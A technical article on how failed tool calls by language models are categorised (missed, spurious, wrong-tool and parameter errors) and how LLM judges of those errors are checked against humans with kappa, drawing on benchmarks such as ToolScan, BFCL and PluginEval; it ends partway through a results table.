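# Error categories for tool-using language models, and how to check the judges that assign them

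## Tool calls, their failures and the measurement of agreement

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a large language model use outside software. The model itself only produces text. A developer describes the available tools to it, such as a web search, a database or an email program, and the model can then reply to a request with a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result. Assistants use tool calls whenever a task needs current data or an action in the world, and so do agents, which are programs in which a model works through a longer task step by step.

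*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the weaknesses of agents and lists errors in calling tools as one of six groups of failure. A model may skip a tool it needed, use one for no reason, or pick the right tool and give it the wrong date. These errors need different remedies, but a single accuracy score does not distinguish them, so researchers sort failed calls into categories. Some use fixed rules. Others use a second language model, which also makes mistakes, so they need to compare its labels with those of human annotators before relying on them.

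### From schema to answer

A tool definition, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, contains a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the tool's parameters and their types. A simple weather tool might look like this:

```
name:         get_weather
description:  Returns the forecast for one city on one day.
parameters:
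  city   text, required   City name, e.g. Lisbon.
  date   text, optional   Day of the forecast, YYYY-MM-DD. Default is today.
```

A call must include every required parameter. The model may leave out an optional one, and the tool then uses the default value, which in this example is the current day.

Suppose that on 10 December 2026 a user asks, "Will it rain in Lisbon on 15 December?" The application sends the model this question with the definitions of all available tools. The model either answers directly or calls a tool. Under OpenAI's default setting, it may make no call, one call or several, but a developer can also force a call or forbid calls. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude usually calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives today's weather as a standard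 case for a tool, and translation, summaries and general-knowledge questions as cases that need none.

Here the model should call a tool, and it produces `get_weather(city="Lisbon", date="2026-12-15")`. This is only a request; the application runs the lookup and sends the result, such as "rain, 14 degrees", back to the model in a second message. The model then uses the result to answer that rain is expected. Longer tasks repeat the cycle until the model stops calling tools. A trace is the full record of a run, from the user's request through the calls and results to the final answer.

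OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls conform to the schema, which rules out an invented parameter name or text where a number belongs. It doesn't check whether the values are correct, such as whether Lisbon is the city the user asked about.

### What can go wrong with one question

If the model has a second tool, `get_air_quality`, with the same two parameters, this small setting produces most of the failures that researchers count.

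| Outcome | Request | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | Will it rain in Lisbon on 15 December? | Calls `get_weather(city="Lisbon", date="2026-12-15")`, receives "rain", answers that it will rain |
| Missed call | The same | Calls nothing and answers that Lisbon is usually mild in December |
| Spurious call | What is the difference between drizzle and rain? | Calls `get_weather(city="London")` |
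| Wrong tool | Will it rain in Lisbon on 15 December? | Calls `get_air_quality(city="Lisbon", date="2026-12-15")` |
| Missing parameter | The same | Calls `get_weather(date="2026-12-15")` |
| Wrong value that fits the schema | The same | Calls `get_weather(city="Lisbon", date="2026-12-14")` |
| Ignored result | The same | Makes the correct call, receives "rain", answers that the day will be dry |

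Some of these failures are easy to detect. A call without a city violates the schema, so the application can reject it immediately. If the model omits the date instead, the call is still valid, and the tool uses its default date and returns the forecast for 10 December, which the model may then present as the forecast for the 15th. A wrong date in the right format also passes the schema check.

Quiet failures are common when the user has left something out. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a user who asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. Its Opus models will usually ask for the location, but a Sonnet model may fill in "New York, NY", which satisfies the schema but didn't come from the user. Albayaydh and colleagues report that models in an earlier benchmark of ambiguous instructions also tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters when they should have asked.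 Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, write incomplete requests on purpose. They construct a complete call and then leave one or more required values out of the user's sentence, as in "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow", so that the right response is to make no call yet.

Choosing the wrong tool is hard to classify because it involves two failures. A model that calls `get_air_quality` when it needs `get_weather` has missed a necessary call and made an unnecessary one. If a scheme allows only one label per request, it needs a precedence order that sets which category to test for first. Schemes with different orders will produce different category rates from the same traces.

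When a model ignores a tool's result, the call doesn't show it, so a checker that examines only calls will count the last row of the table as a success. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gives this failure its own category, which raters can assign only by comparing the final answer with the tool's result.

### Equal accuracy, opposite repairs

A test has 50 positive queries, which need a tool call, and 50 negative queries, which should not trigger one. Two models both score 80% on it but make different errors. Model A misses 20 needed calls and makes no spurious ones. Model B makes every needed call with the right values but also makes 20 spurious ones.

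Model A calls tools too rarely. Anthropic's guide suggests an instruction such as "Use the tools to investigate before responding" for such models. Model B needs the opposite, and the same guide suggests "Use your judgment about whether to call a tool or respond directly" to keep calling conservative. A developer who saw only that both models scored 80% and gave both the first instruction would probably help A and make B worse. A third model could score 80% with 20 wrong dates, and neither instruction would help it much. For this problem, OpenAI advises describing each parameter and its format explicitly, and letting code fill in any value the application already has.

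The score also depends on the mix of requests. If the same two models are tested on 90 positive and 10 negative queries, A still misses 40% of needed calls, so it makes 36 errors and scores 64%. B still makes a spurious call on 40% of negative queries, so it makes 4 errors and scores 96%. Real benchmarks are often lopsided like this. For example, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,500 positive and 500 negative queries in *PluginEval*. Separate rates for missed calls, as a share of positive queries, and spurious calls, as a share of negative queries, do not depend on the mix.

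### Gold calls and why exact matching fails

To count these failures, a benchmark records a gold call for each request, the call that counts as correct. For a negative query or a request that lacks a required value, the correct response is to make no call.

Gold calls contain errors. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) corrected 71 of the gold labels, or 14%, in ConFETTI, a benchmark of 506 conversational turns written by human annotators. Some gold calls named the wrong function, and others contained a value that did not match the conversation. The paper also edited the conversation in 86 entries, nearly always because a user had given a date without a year while the gold call included one. The weather question also omits the year. If it had been written in 2023, the gold date would be 2023-12-15, and a model that sensibly assumed the current year would be marked wrong.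 The 14% may well be too low, because a human reviewer checked only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged, and any errors GPT-5 missed remain.

Even when the gold call is correct, evaluators must decide what counts as a match. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why the field had no standard benchmark before theirs, one of which is that it is hard to judge whether a call is valid. Their method parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name, parameter names and values, and compares the parts. This avoids running the tools and scales to thousands of functions. However, a plain text comparison of the values will reject many that are right.

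When a checker marks a correct call wrong, the cause is usually a difference in how a date or name is written. Agarwal and colleagues found calls that the Berkeley checker had marked wrong because the model wrote "15 June" and the gold call "15th June", or because only one of two timestamps ended in a "Z" for universal time. "Illinois" and "IL" also name the same state. Default values cause a related problem. If a user asks for today's weather and the tool defaults to today, a call that omits the date does the same thing as one that includes it, but a checker that requires every parameter in the gold call will fail the first if the gold call includes the date.

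Agarwal and colleagues scored one model's outputs on about 155,600 requests from five datasets with the Berkeley checker and then with their own more tolerant one, and measured accuracy rose from 35% to 86%. Differences in wording explain only part of that gap, since the Berkeley checker also compared lists in strict order and aborted on nested objects. On the single-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark, which the Berkeley checker was designed for, accuracy rose from 84% to 87%.

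One could compare values with the user's own words instead of a gold call. *RGFC* (2026), a paper on matching calls against a registry of known functions, includes such measures alongside separate scores for the function name and the required parameters. They catch values with no basis in the request, like the "New York, NY" above. But they are lexical, and *RGFC* acknowledges that one of them can penalize valid paraphrases. For example, a model that correctly turns "15 December" into "2026-12-15" produces a string that is not in the request.

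### Language models as judges

Many researchers use a language model to decide whether two values mean the same thing, because this is a question about language. An LLM judge is a model prompted to score or label another model's output. The prompt usually contains the user's request, either the call or the whole trace, and instructions. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short reason.

Some judges also receive the correct answer. In *PluginEval*, Xu and colleagues use a gold-anchored judge, which must treat the gold call as the only standard of correctness. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) also gives its judge the expected arguments and tells it to accept exact or functionally equivalent matches, such as a reworded key phrase. When a request needs several calls, the judge gives a 1 if every expected call has a match and a 0 otherwise. Small choices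 in such a prompt affect which errors the score can reveal. Under this rule, for example, a model could make all the expected calls, add three spurious ones, and still score 1.

Judges are attractive because they are tolerant, but that tolerance can also lead them to miss errors. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong model to label their training data but gave it up because it was expensive, its verdicts changed between runs, and it often passed calls whose values were subtly wrong. A judge that accepts "2026-12-14" in place of "2026-12-15" will undercount the kind of error that strict mode cannot prevent. Agarwal and colleagues did keep an LLM judge as one of several checks on their rule-based scorer, alongside unit tests and manual review, which seems a reasonable use for a judge of unknown accuracy.

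### Raw agreement and kappa

To check a judge's accuracy, human annotators first label the same items. Suppose a human and a judge each mark the same 100 calls as containing an error or not.

| | Judge: error | Judge: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: error** | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| **Human: no error** | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| **Total** | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items that received the same label from both, here (40 + 40)/100, or 80%. That figure flatters the judge, because two raters who labelled at random would also agree now and then. Kappa, a coefficient that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

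kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed raw agreement. Pe is the agreement to expect if each rater kept their own overall proportions but assigned the labels without looking at the items. The human marks 52% of calls as errors and the judge 48%, so by chance both would mark an error on 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496 of the items. Both would mark no error on 0.48 × 0.52, which is again 0.2496. Pe is the sum, 0.4992, and

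kappa = (0.80 − 0.4992) / (1 − 0.4992) = 0.3008 / 0.5008 ≈ 0.60.

The denominator is the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement, and the judge has covered about 60% of it. A kappa of 1 means the labels are identical, 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters. For three or more, researchers commonly use a version that Joseph Fleiss published in 1971.

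Now let the same two raters look for something rare. They examine 100 calls and mark which of them are spurious.

| | Judge: spurious | Judge: not spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: spurious** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Human: not spurious** | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| **Total** | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 96%. But each rater answers "not spurious" 97% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418)/(1 − 0.9418) = 0.0182/0.0582, or about 0.31. Agreement rose by 16 points, but kappa fell by half. This is the prevalence effect. When one label is rare, expected agreement is already close to 1, so a handful of disagreements is enough to lower kappa sharply.

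Soni had a rule-based classifier and two LLM judges label the same traces. For unnecessary tool calls, their raw agreement was 95%, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.23. Soni attributes the low kappa to the rarity of the label, and the arithmetic supports that.

Those grounds don't justify dismissing every low kappa, though. Of the five calls in the second table that either rater marked as spurious, they agreed on one. That is a good reason to worry if the judge is meant to find spurious calls, since the 96% agreement comes almost entirely from calls that neither rater marked. A judge that answered "not spurious" every time without reading anything would reach 97% raw agreement with the same human, one point higher than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be exactly 0.

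Kappa also does not show the direction of the judge's errors. If all 20 disagreements in the first table were errors that the human found and the judge passed (giving counts of 40, 20, 0 and 40), raw agreement would stay at 80% and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.62, but the judge would report an error rate of 40% where the human found 60%. Only the four counts show this difference, and any correction of the judge's measured rate has to start from them.

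Papers often describe kappa in words, usually using the bands from a 1977 article by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These cut-offs are conventions that weren't derived from anything, and in small samples kappa can easily cross them. If the judge in the first table had caught one more of the 12 errors it passed, kappa would be 0.62 and the agreement "substantial". In the second table, catching one more spurious call would raise kappa from 0.31 to 0.56. Comparing the judge's kappa with the kappa between two human annotators on the same items is more informative. A judge's 0.60 is close to human agreement if the annotators reach 0.65, but far below it if they reach 0.95.

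## Sorting failed calls by rule: ToolScan, the Berkeley checker and the International Tool Calling dataset

A program that sorts failed calls by fixed rules always gives the same trace the same label and costs almost nothing to run. It can use the tool's schema, the gold call and any error message the tool returned. Soni ran such a program alongside two LLM judges, but many researchers have relied on rules alone.

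### ToolScan's seven error types

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set out one of the earlier schemes in *TOOLSCAN*, first released as SpecTool. They had noticed that models with similar success rates on an existing benchmark failed in different ways, and defined seven types of error.

| Error type | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Insufficient calls | Makes too few calls to complete the request |
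| Wrong argument value | Supplies a wrong value, or leaves out a required argument |
| Wrong argument name | Invents a parameter that the tool doesn't have |
| Wrong argument type | Writes the text "True", for example, where the tool expects a logical value |
| Repeated call | Makes exactly the same call again |
| Wrong function name | Invents a tool that is not on the list |
| Invalid format | Ignores the required output format |

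GPT-3.5, for example, used a wrong value when it answered a request for food jokes with a call for workplace jokes. When a user asked for details of a film and the American services that stream it, GPT-4 fetched only the details.

The team selected the 150 test queries from about 600 that GPT-4 had generated from older benchmark questions. Human annotators recorded more than one acceptable sequence of calls where several would work. To count insufficient calls and wrong values, the program compares a run with each recorded sequence and keeps the lowest error count. It detects the other five error types from the schema and the run alone, for example by checking whether a tool exists or a call repeats an earlier one.

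Each model gets a score from 0 to 1 for each error type, where 1 means no errors. Code-Llama-13B and Mixtral-8x22B had nearly the same success rates, completing 41% and 40% of the queries. But Code-Llama scored only 0.66 on format and 0.69 on repeated calls, while Mixtral scored 0.99 and 0.92. Mixtral did worse on argument types (0.60 against 0.72) and values (0.62 against 0.70). A developer would therefore work on Code-Llama's output format and Mixtral's arguments.

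The scheme has no error type for choosing a real but unsuitable tool. When a model picks `get_patent_with_title` instead of `get_patent_with_title_and_date`, Kokane and colleagues treat this as a cause of insufficient calls. The test also can't measure spurious calls on queries that need no tools, because all 150 of its queries need them.

The error types also overlap. Mixtral-8x7B scored between 0.10 and 0.20 on all seven, which, read literally, means that each type of error affected at least 80% of its steps. An unparseable response has no argument types to get wrong, so ToolScan probably counts one malformed response under several error types. Its formula also divides by the number of steps a model may take, not the number of calls it makes, so a model that may take ten steps and makes two calls, both with wrong argument types, scores 0.8.

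### From matching to labels: the Berkeley checker

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has a gold answer for each item, and its checker compares the parsed call with that answer piece by piece. UK AI Security Institute's *BFCL*, an implementation of the benchmark, includes an item about the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 throws of a loaded die. The schema has three required parameters, and the gold call is:

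```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

The leaderboard scores this item by running the call and comparing results, but the call can still illustrate a syntax-tree comparison. Function and parameter names must match exactly, including capitals, according to the summary of the rules in *UniACE* (2026). A call that omits `p` has a missing parameter, one that writes `trials=20` has an invented parameter name, and one that writes `k="five"` has a type error. If the call passes these checks, the checker compares the values, and `p=0.5` would fail. When a request needs several calls, their number must match the gold answer, and *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) adds that a single wrong call fails the whole item.

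The gold answers are in a separate folder, which NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* shows as `possible_answer`. They can list several acceptable values for one parameter, such as "NYC" and "New York City". This only helps with variants that the people writing the answers thought of in advance.

*Notation Matters* (2026) rates the Berkeley benchmark the most reproducible of the four it uses, because the matcher avoids the cost and variance of an LLM judge. The current version also offers a judge mode, and *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites an audit that found 20% misalignment between that judge and humans. The same paper notes that the functions in this version are stand-ins that return their arguments unchanged, so the matcher's score measures how well a model writes a call, not whether it completes the task.

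In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used the Berkeley checker to label errors for training probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a call is wrong. They ran 18 open models on 750 Berkeley items each and sorted every output into one of seven outcomes: correct, wrong value, missing parameter, unnecessary call, invented tool or parameter name, type error, and syntax error. Three of the models show how much the mix of outcomes differs.

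| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Type error | Syntax error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 7.2% | 37.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| granite-20b-code | 57.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

These are true error rates, since each figure is a percentage of all 750 items. Llama and granite have similar accuracy, but Llama mostly gets data types wrong, while granite often produces output that the checker can't parse.

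The rates still depend on the choice of items. Qwen3-8B fails 4% of the 400 single-tool Python items and 4.5% of the 200 with several Python tools, but 40% of the 100 Java items and 38% of the 50 JavaScript items. Of its 84 errors, 59 come from the fifth of the test that isn't in Python. Yeats and colleagues also ran five of the models on about 35,800 Python requests from another dataset. For four of them, including Qwen3-8B, type errors fell from between 4% and 5% to less than 0.1%. Anyone who deploys these four models with Python tools can probably ignore type errors, even though they look important in the Berkeley results.

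The outcome "unnecessary call" can only cover surplus calls on positive queries, because every item in these parts of the benchmark requires a call. It accounts for less than 4% of outputs for every model, but this figure doesn't measure how often the models would call a tool for a question like the one about drizzle and rain. There is no label for missed calls. If a model answers in prose, the checker finds no call to parse and presumably counts the output as a syntax error.

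### Shares of errors and error rates

*Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) tests 24 models on 1,750 requests for real online services, drawn from a collection that covers 40 countries and 29 languages. It divides errors into selection errors (invented, missing or extra tools) and invocation errors (wrong, missing or extra parameters).

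The mix of errors differs widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Pro invented no tools, and 86% of its selection errors were missing tools. For GPT-4o, 47% of selection errors were invented tools and 50% were missing tools. The mix can also differ between two versions of one model. Wrong values made up 58% of invocation errors for Hammer 2.0 but only 17% for Hammer 2.1, where 64% were missing parameters.

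Zhang and Zhu discuss some of these figures as rates, but the three percentages in each group add up to 100 for every model. They are shares of the errors that a model made:

share = errors of one type / all errors in the group

error rate = errors of one type / all opportunities to make that error

The share of a model's errors that are invented tools doesn't measure how often the model fails or invents tools. GPT-4o has the largest such share of all 24 models, but it also has the highest precision in choosing tools. Of the tools it called, 89% were correct, so invented tools can make up at most 11% of its calls. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has a smaller share of invented tools, 38%, but 51% of the tools it called were wrong.

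Shares can even reverse a ranking. The same paper reports recall, the percentage of required tools that a model called correctly. Subtracting recall from 100% gives the percentage it did not call correctly.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tools, as a share of selection errors | 80.2% | 52.0% |
| Required tools not called correctly | 16.3% | 48.6% |

Out of 1,000 required tools, DeepSeek-V3 fails to call about 163 and Qwen2.5-72B about 486. Missing tools are still a larger share of DeepSeek-V3's errors than of Qwen2.5-72B's, because DeepSeek-V3 makes few other errors and invents almost no tools.

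DeepSeek would still have fewer missing tools than Qwen if the second row were narrower. When a model calls an invented tool in place of the right one, the row also counts the right one as missing, while the error table may list only the invention. If every invented tool replaced a required one, removing those cases would leave about 162 missing tools per 1,000 for DeepSeek and 264 for Qwen.

Error shares help a developer who has already chosen a model decide which of its errors to work on first, but they mislead when used to compare models. If a model stops inventing tools, missed tools will make up a larger share of its errors even if it misses as many as before.

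Counts per task have a similar problem. In *AgentEscapeBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models solve escape-room puzzles with chains of tools, and sorted failed calls by the error message returned. On puzzles with 20 linked elements, MiniMax-M2 left out required parameters 13.4 times per puzzle and GPT-5 10.9 times. But MiniMax-M2 also made more calls, about 151 per puzzle against 120, so both models made about nine such errors per 100 calls.

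### Where wrong parameters come from

Knowing that a model gets parameters wrong doesn't explain why it does so. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied the causes by changing a model's input and watching which errors increased. They first had three annotators read traces from a tool-using model called ToolLLaMA, and arrived at five types of parameter failure:

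- Missing information: the call lacks a parameter that the task needs.
- Redundant information: the call adds a valid parameter that the user didn't ask for, such as a limit on the number of results.
- Hallucinated name: the call uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have.
- Task deviation: a value doesn't match the request, such as the region "US" for a question about Australia.
- Specification mismatch: a value has the wrong type, range or format, such as "Australia" where the tool expects an abbreviation.

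The annotators discussed and revised these types until their kappa passed 0.9, so this figure doesn't show how well a newcomer would apply the scheme.

Xiong and colleagues collected 600 runs from each of four models and used the original correct behaviour as the reference. They then altered the input in 15 ways, reran the task and compared the new parameters with the reference. Six alterations changed the tool's documentation, four changed the user's request, and five changed what earlier tools had returned.

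Removing one parameter from the request had the largest effect, leading to task deviation in 42% to 59% of runs because the models made up a value for what was missing. Wrong data types in the documentation led to specification mismatches in 20% to 24% of runs, while no other change raised that rate above 8%. Deleting the descriptions of required parameters increased missing information, most clearly for ToolLLaMA, at 22%. The researchers attribute invented parameter names to the models themselves, because the rate stayed below 4% whatever they changed.

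The smaller effects are harder to interpret because the results include no rerun on unchanged input. GPT-3.5 deviated from the task in 19% of runs when the descriptions were missing, but also in 19% when only the spelling of field names in a tool's output changed. Much of that 19% is probably ordinary variation between runs. ToolLLaMA deviated in less than 1% of runs after the same spelling changes, so its results are easier to trust.

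Some of these causes are easy to fix. In *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) added one example of a valid input to each tool description for a ticketing system. The fraction of test cases with a type error fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and the fraction without any error rose from 0.11 to 0.76.

### One failure, several labels

More than half of the failed runs in the parameter study showed several types of failure at once. A classifier can keep all the labels or choose one.

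Bandlamudi and colleagues keep them all and report the fraction of test cases in which each type occurred. For Llama-3.1-405B, 65% of cases contained an error, but the fractions for the ten types add up to 1.24, an average of about 1.9 types per failed case. The fractions show how common each type is, but not how many failures a developer would eliminate by fixing one type, since most cases with that type may have another error too.

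Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, choose one label by a precedence order. They studied voice assistants, in which software first transcribes speech and a language model then turns the transcript into a tool call. They altered single words in the transcripts of 210 requests, for example changing "Set the temperature to 22" to 32. In 216 cases the model had made the right decision from the original transcript and a wrong one from the altered version. Each case gets the first label in this list that fits:

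| Order | Category | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malformed output | 6 |
| 2 | Wrong decision about whether to call a tool | 17 |
| 3 | Wrong tool | 42 |
| 4 | Missing or invalid parameters | 48 |
| 5 | Wrong parameter value | 103 |

This order makes sense because comparing parameter values with the gold call is pointless if the model used a different tool. The count of six malformed outputs is complete, but the order makes 103 a minimum for wrong values, because a call that lacks one parameter and has a wrong value in another counts only in row four. Wang and colleagues add that the order describes the final output and does not show which mistake the model made first.

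They apply the same logic to accuracy. A correct call needs the right tool and then the right parameters, so:

call accuracy = tool accuracy × parameter accuracy given the right tool

With the original transcripts, 540 requests needed a call. The model chose the right tool for 493 of them (91.3%) and got every parameter right in 441 of those 493 (89.5%), so it handled 81.7% of the 540 requests correctly. The other 54 requests needed no call, and the model handled 48 of them correctly, so overall accuracy was 489 out of 594 (82.3%).

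When the model worked from transcripts by the speech recogniser Whisper, tool accuracy fell to 86.9%, parameter accuracy to 85.1% and overall accuracy to 74.9%. Transcription errors therefore affected the choice of tool and the choice of parameters by about the same amount, which can't be inferred from overall accuracy alone.

The second factor, parameter accuracy, is measured only on requests for which the model chose the right tool, so its denominator differs between models. Suppose model A chooses the right tool for 90 of 100 requests and gets the parameters right in 72, while model B chooses the right tool for 60 and gets the parameters right in 54. Parameter accuracy is 80% for A and 90% for B, although A makes 18 more correct calls. B may be better with parameters, or it may fail to find the right tool for the harder requests, which are then excluded from its parameter accuracy. Comparing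 the models on requests for which both chose the right tool would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a rule can settle

A program can use the schema alone to check whether a call parses, whether the tool and parameter names exist, whether the types are correct and whether a required parameter is missing. People have no reason to disagree about these labels. A program can also use error messages to identify failures that are not the model's fault, such as timeouts and missing permissions. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) puts these failures in a separate category.

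But better models make few of the errors that a program can detect from the schema. Claude Opus 4.6 left out a required parameter 0.3 times in about 100 calls on the 20-element escape-room puzzles. In the probe study, the most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, failed on 8.8% of items, and almost half of those failures were wrong values, which a program can't recognise from the schema.

Comparing a call with a gold call reveals such values, but it can still count harmless differences in spelling as errors. Bandlamudi and colleagues list "John Doe" for "john doe" as an example of a value mismatch, and "priority" for "Priority" as an incorrect value. The first is almost certainly harmless. The second is harmless only if the service ignores capitalization, and one would have to run the call to find out. They found value mismatches in 44% of test cases for Llama-3.1-405B, but the figure doesn't show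 how many of those calls would have worked.

Measuring how similar two values are doesn't solve this. Xiong and colleagues calculated the word overlap between failed values and the reference. When the documentation gave wrong data types, 58% of Qwen2.5-Plus's task deviations and specification mismatches exceeded a threshold of 0.8. High overlap could mean a harmless change in wording, or a long value with one important word wrong.

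Rules are also less reliable when a request has several valid solutions. ToolScan's annotators recorded alternative sequences of calls, but a model still loses points for a valid sequence they didn't record. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) instead infers the effects of calls from changes in a simulated environment, so it doesn't need a gold call for each way of producing an effect. This works only for effects that the simulation includes. The simulation's function for placing an order doesn't reduce the account balance, and the one for contacting customer support changes nothing, so the benchmark uses human labels for such cases.

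## PluginEval: a judge that compares each call with a gold call

A language model can overlook harmless spelling differences that would make a rule reject a call. But if it is asked whether a call is correct, it may decide for itself what the user wanted and get that wrong. In PluginEval, which they released in August 2026, Xu and colleagues ask their gold-anchored judge only whether the model's call means the same as the gold call.

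PluginEval contains 3,000 queries in Chinese, 2,500 positive and 500 negative, and 63 tools, which Xu and colleagues call plugins.

### How the gold calls were made

The benchmark splits the choice of a tool into three decisions: whether the request needs a tool, whether this plugin is relevant, and whether the request allows a valid call. If the plugin is for weather, a question about the difference between drizzle and rain needs no tool, and a question about air quality needs a different one. "What will the weather be like?" doesn't allow a valid call because it names no place.

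Language models propose candidate gold calls. A program checks each candidate against the schema, evaluators check its content, and the system runs it on the real service. The content check matters most. When Xu and colleagues removed it, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, because a call can be valid, run without an error and still return something irrelevant.

Failed candidates go back for correction. This step raised the share of candidates that eventually passed from 11.1% to 39.7%. About 60% still never passed, so the benchmark probably leaves out some realistic requests for which the models couldn't write an acceptable call.

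A language model writes the queries from a description of each plugin's abilities, the intentions it serves and its limits. Some queries should trigger the plugin, and others only look as if they should. These misleading negatives make it much harder for a model to avoid unneeded calls on PluginEval than on a set of general-knowledge questions.

### From calls to a label

The judge works in three steps.

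1. A program compares the names of the tools that the model called with those in the gold call. The names must match exactly. If a required tool is absent, the query counts as a missed call.
2. The program sets aside calls that have no comparable arguments, so the language model never judges them.
3. For the remaining calls, the language model answers yes or no: do the two sets of arguments mean the same? A "no" makes the query a parameter error.

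On a negative query there is nothing to compare, and any call is spurious.

Suppose that on Thursday, 10 December 2026, a user writes, "Find me a train from Shanghai to Hangzhou this Saturday, and will it rain there?" The request needs two tools, and the gold calls are:

```
search_trains(from="Shanghai", to="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-12")
get_weather(city="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-12")
```

A model produces:

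```
search_trains(from="Shanghai City", to="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-12")
get_weather(city="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-11")
```

Both tool names match, and both calls have arguments to compare. The judge should accept the train search, since "Shanghai City" and "Shanghai" are the same place. It should reject the weather call because its date, Friday, is wrong. One rejected call is enough to fail the query, so the label is parameter error. Xu and colleagues divide parameter errors into date and time errors, missing arguments and incorrect values. This is a date and time error.

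Other answers to the same request would receive these labels:

| What the model does | Label |
|---|---|
| Makes both gold calls | Correct |
| Searches for trains but doesn't check the weather | Missed call |
| Calls `get_air_quality` in place of `get_weather` | Missed call |
| Makes both calls but leaves out the train's destination | Parameter error |
| Makes both gold calls and also searches for hotels | Apparently correct |

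The model gets no credit for the half of the request that it handled correctly, so requests with several tools are harder even when each call is easy. A model that gets 90% of its calls right, with errors falling at random, would complete 81% of requests with two calls and 66% of those with four.

Matching by name is also not enough when a request needs the same tool twice, for example to compare the weather in Shanghai and Hangzhou, because the name doesn't show which of the model's calls to compare with which gold call. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of 1,000 travel requests, converts the text of each call into a numerical representation and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the greatest overall similarity.

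They then accept a pair if the calls are identical, if they return the same response, or if GPT-4o considers them equivalent. Comparing the responses handles default values without a judge, whereas a judge that sees only the arguments needs information about the defaults.

### Keeping the judge to the gold call

Xu and colleagues also instruct the judge not to add requirements to the gold call. Suppose the train tool has an optional parameter for seat class, and the gold call leaves it out. The judge must not mark the model down for omitting it on the grounds that a careful assistant would have specified second class.

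Explicit instructions of this kind seem useful. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts often gave a judge a reference answer with little guidance on how to use it, so the judge improved only modestly. One of the paper's own prompts tells the judge to act mainly as a matcher and choose the output closer to the reference.

A judge may still fail to follow an instruction to grade against a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 language models to grade answers against them. Correct grading meant accepting answers that matched the false reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because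 they contradicted its own knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66. So prompt wording helps, but the choice of judge matters more.

Judges probably have less trouble with tool calls than with science questions. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops on facts that change quickly, presumably because models hold weaker beliefs about them, and a judge has no prior belief about which day a particular user wants to travel. Conflicts are more likely over things the judge does have beliefs about, such as a city's airport code or the current year.

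A judge that follows this instruction perfectly also repeats every mistake in the gold calls. If the user asked for a second-class seat and the gold call omitted it, the judge would have to pass a model that ignored the request. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judges Follow the Reference* that judges tend to favour a value stated in their input even when it is wrong. This tendency helps gold-anchored judging only when the gold call is right, although human reviewers did rate at least 96% of a sample of PluginEval's gold records as valid.

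### Five models, five error profiles

Xu and colleagues tested five models. The rates for missed calls and parameter errors are percentages of positive queries, and the rate for spurious calls is a percentage of negative queries.

| Model | Positive queries correct | Missed call | Parameter error | Spurious call | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% | 68.2% |
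| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 28.9% | 64.3% |
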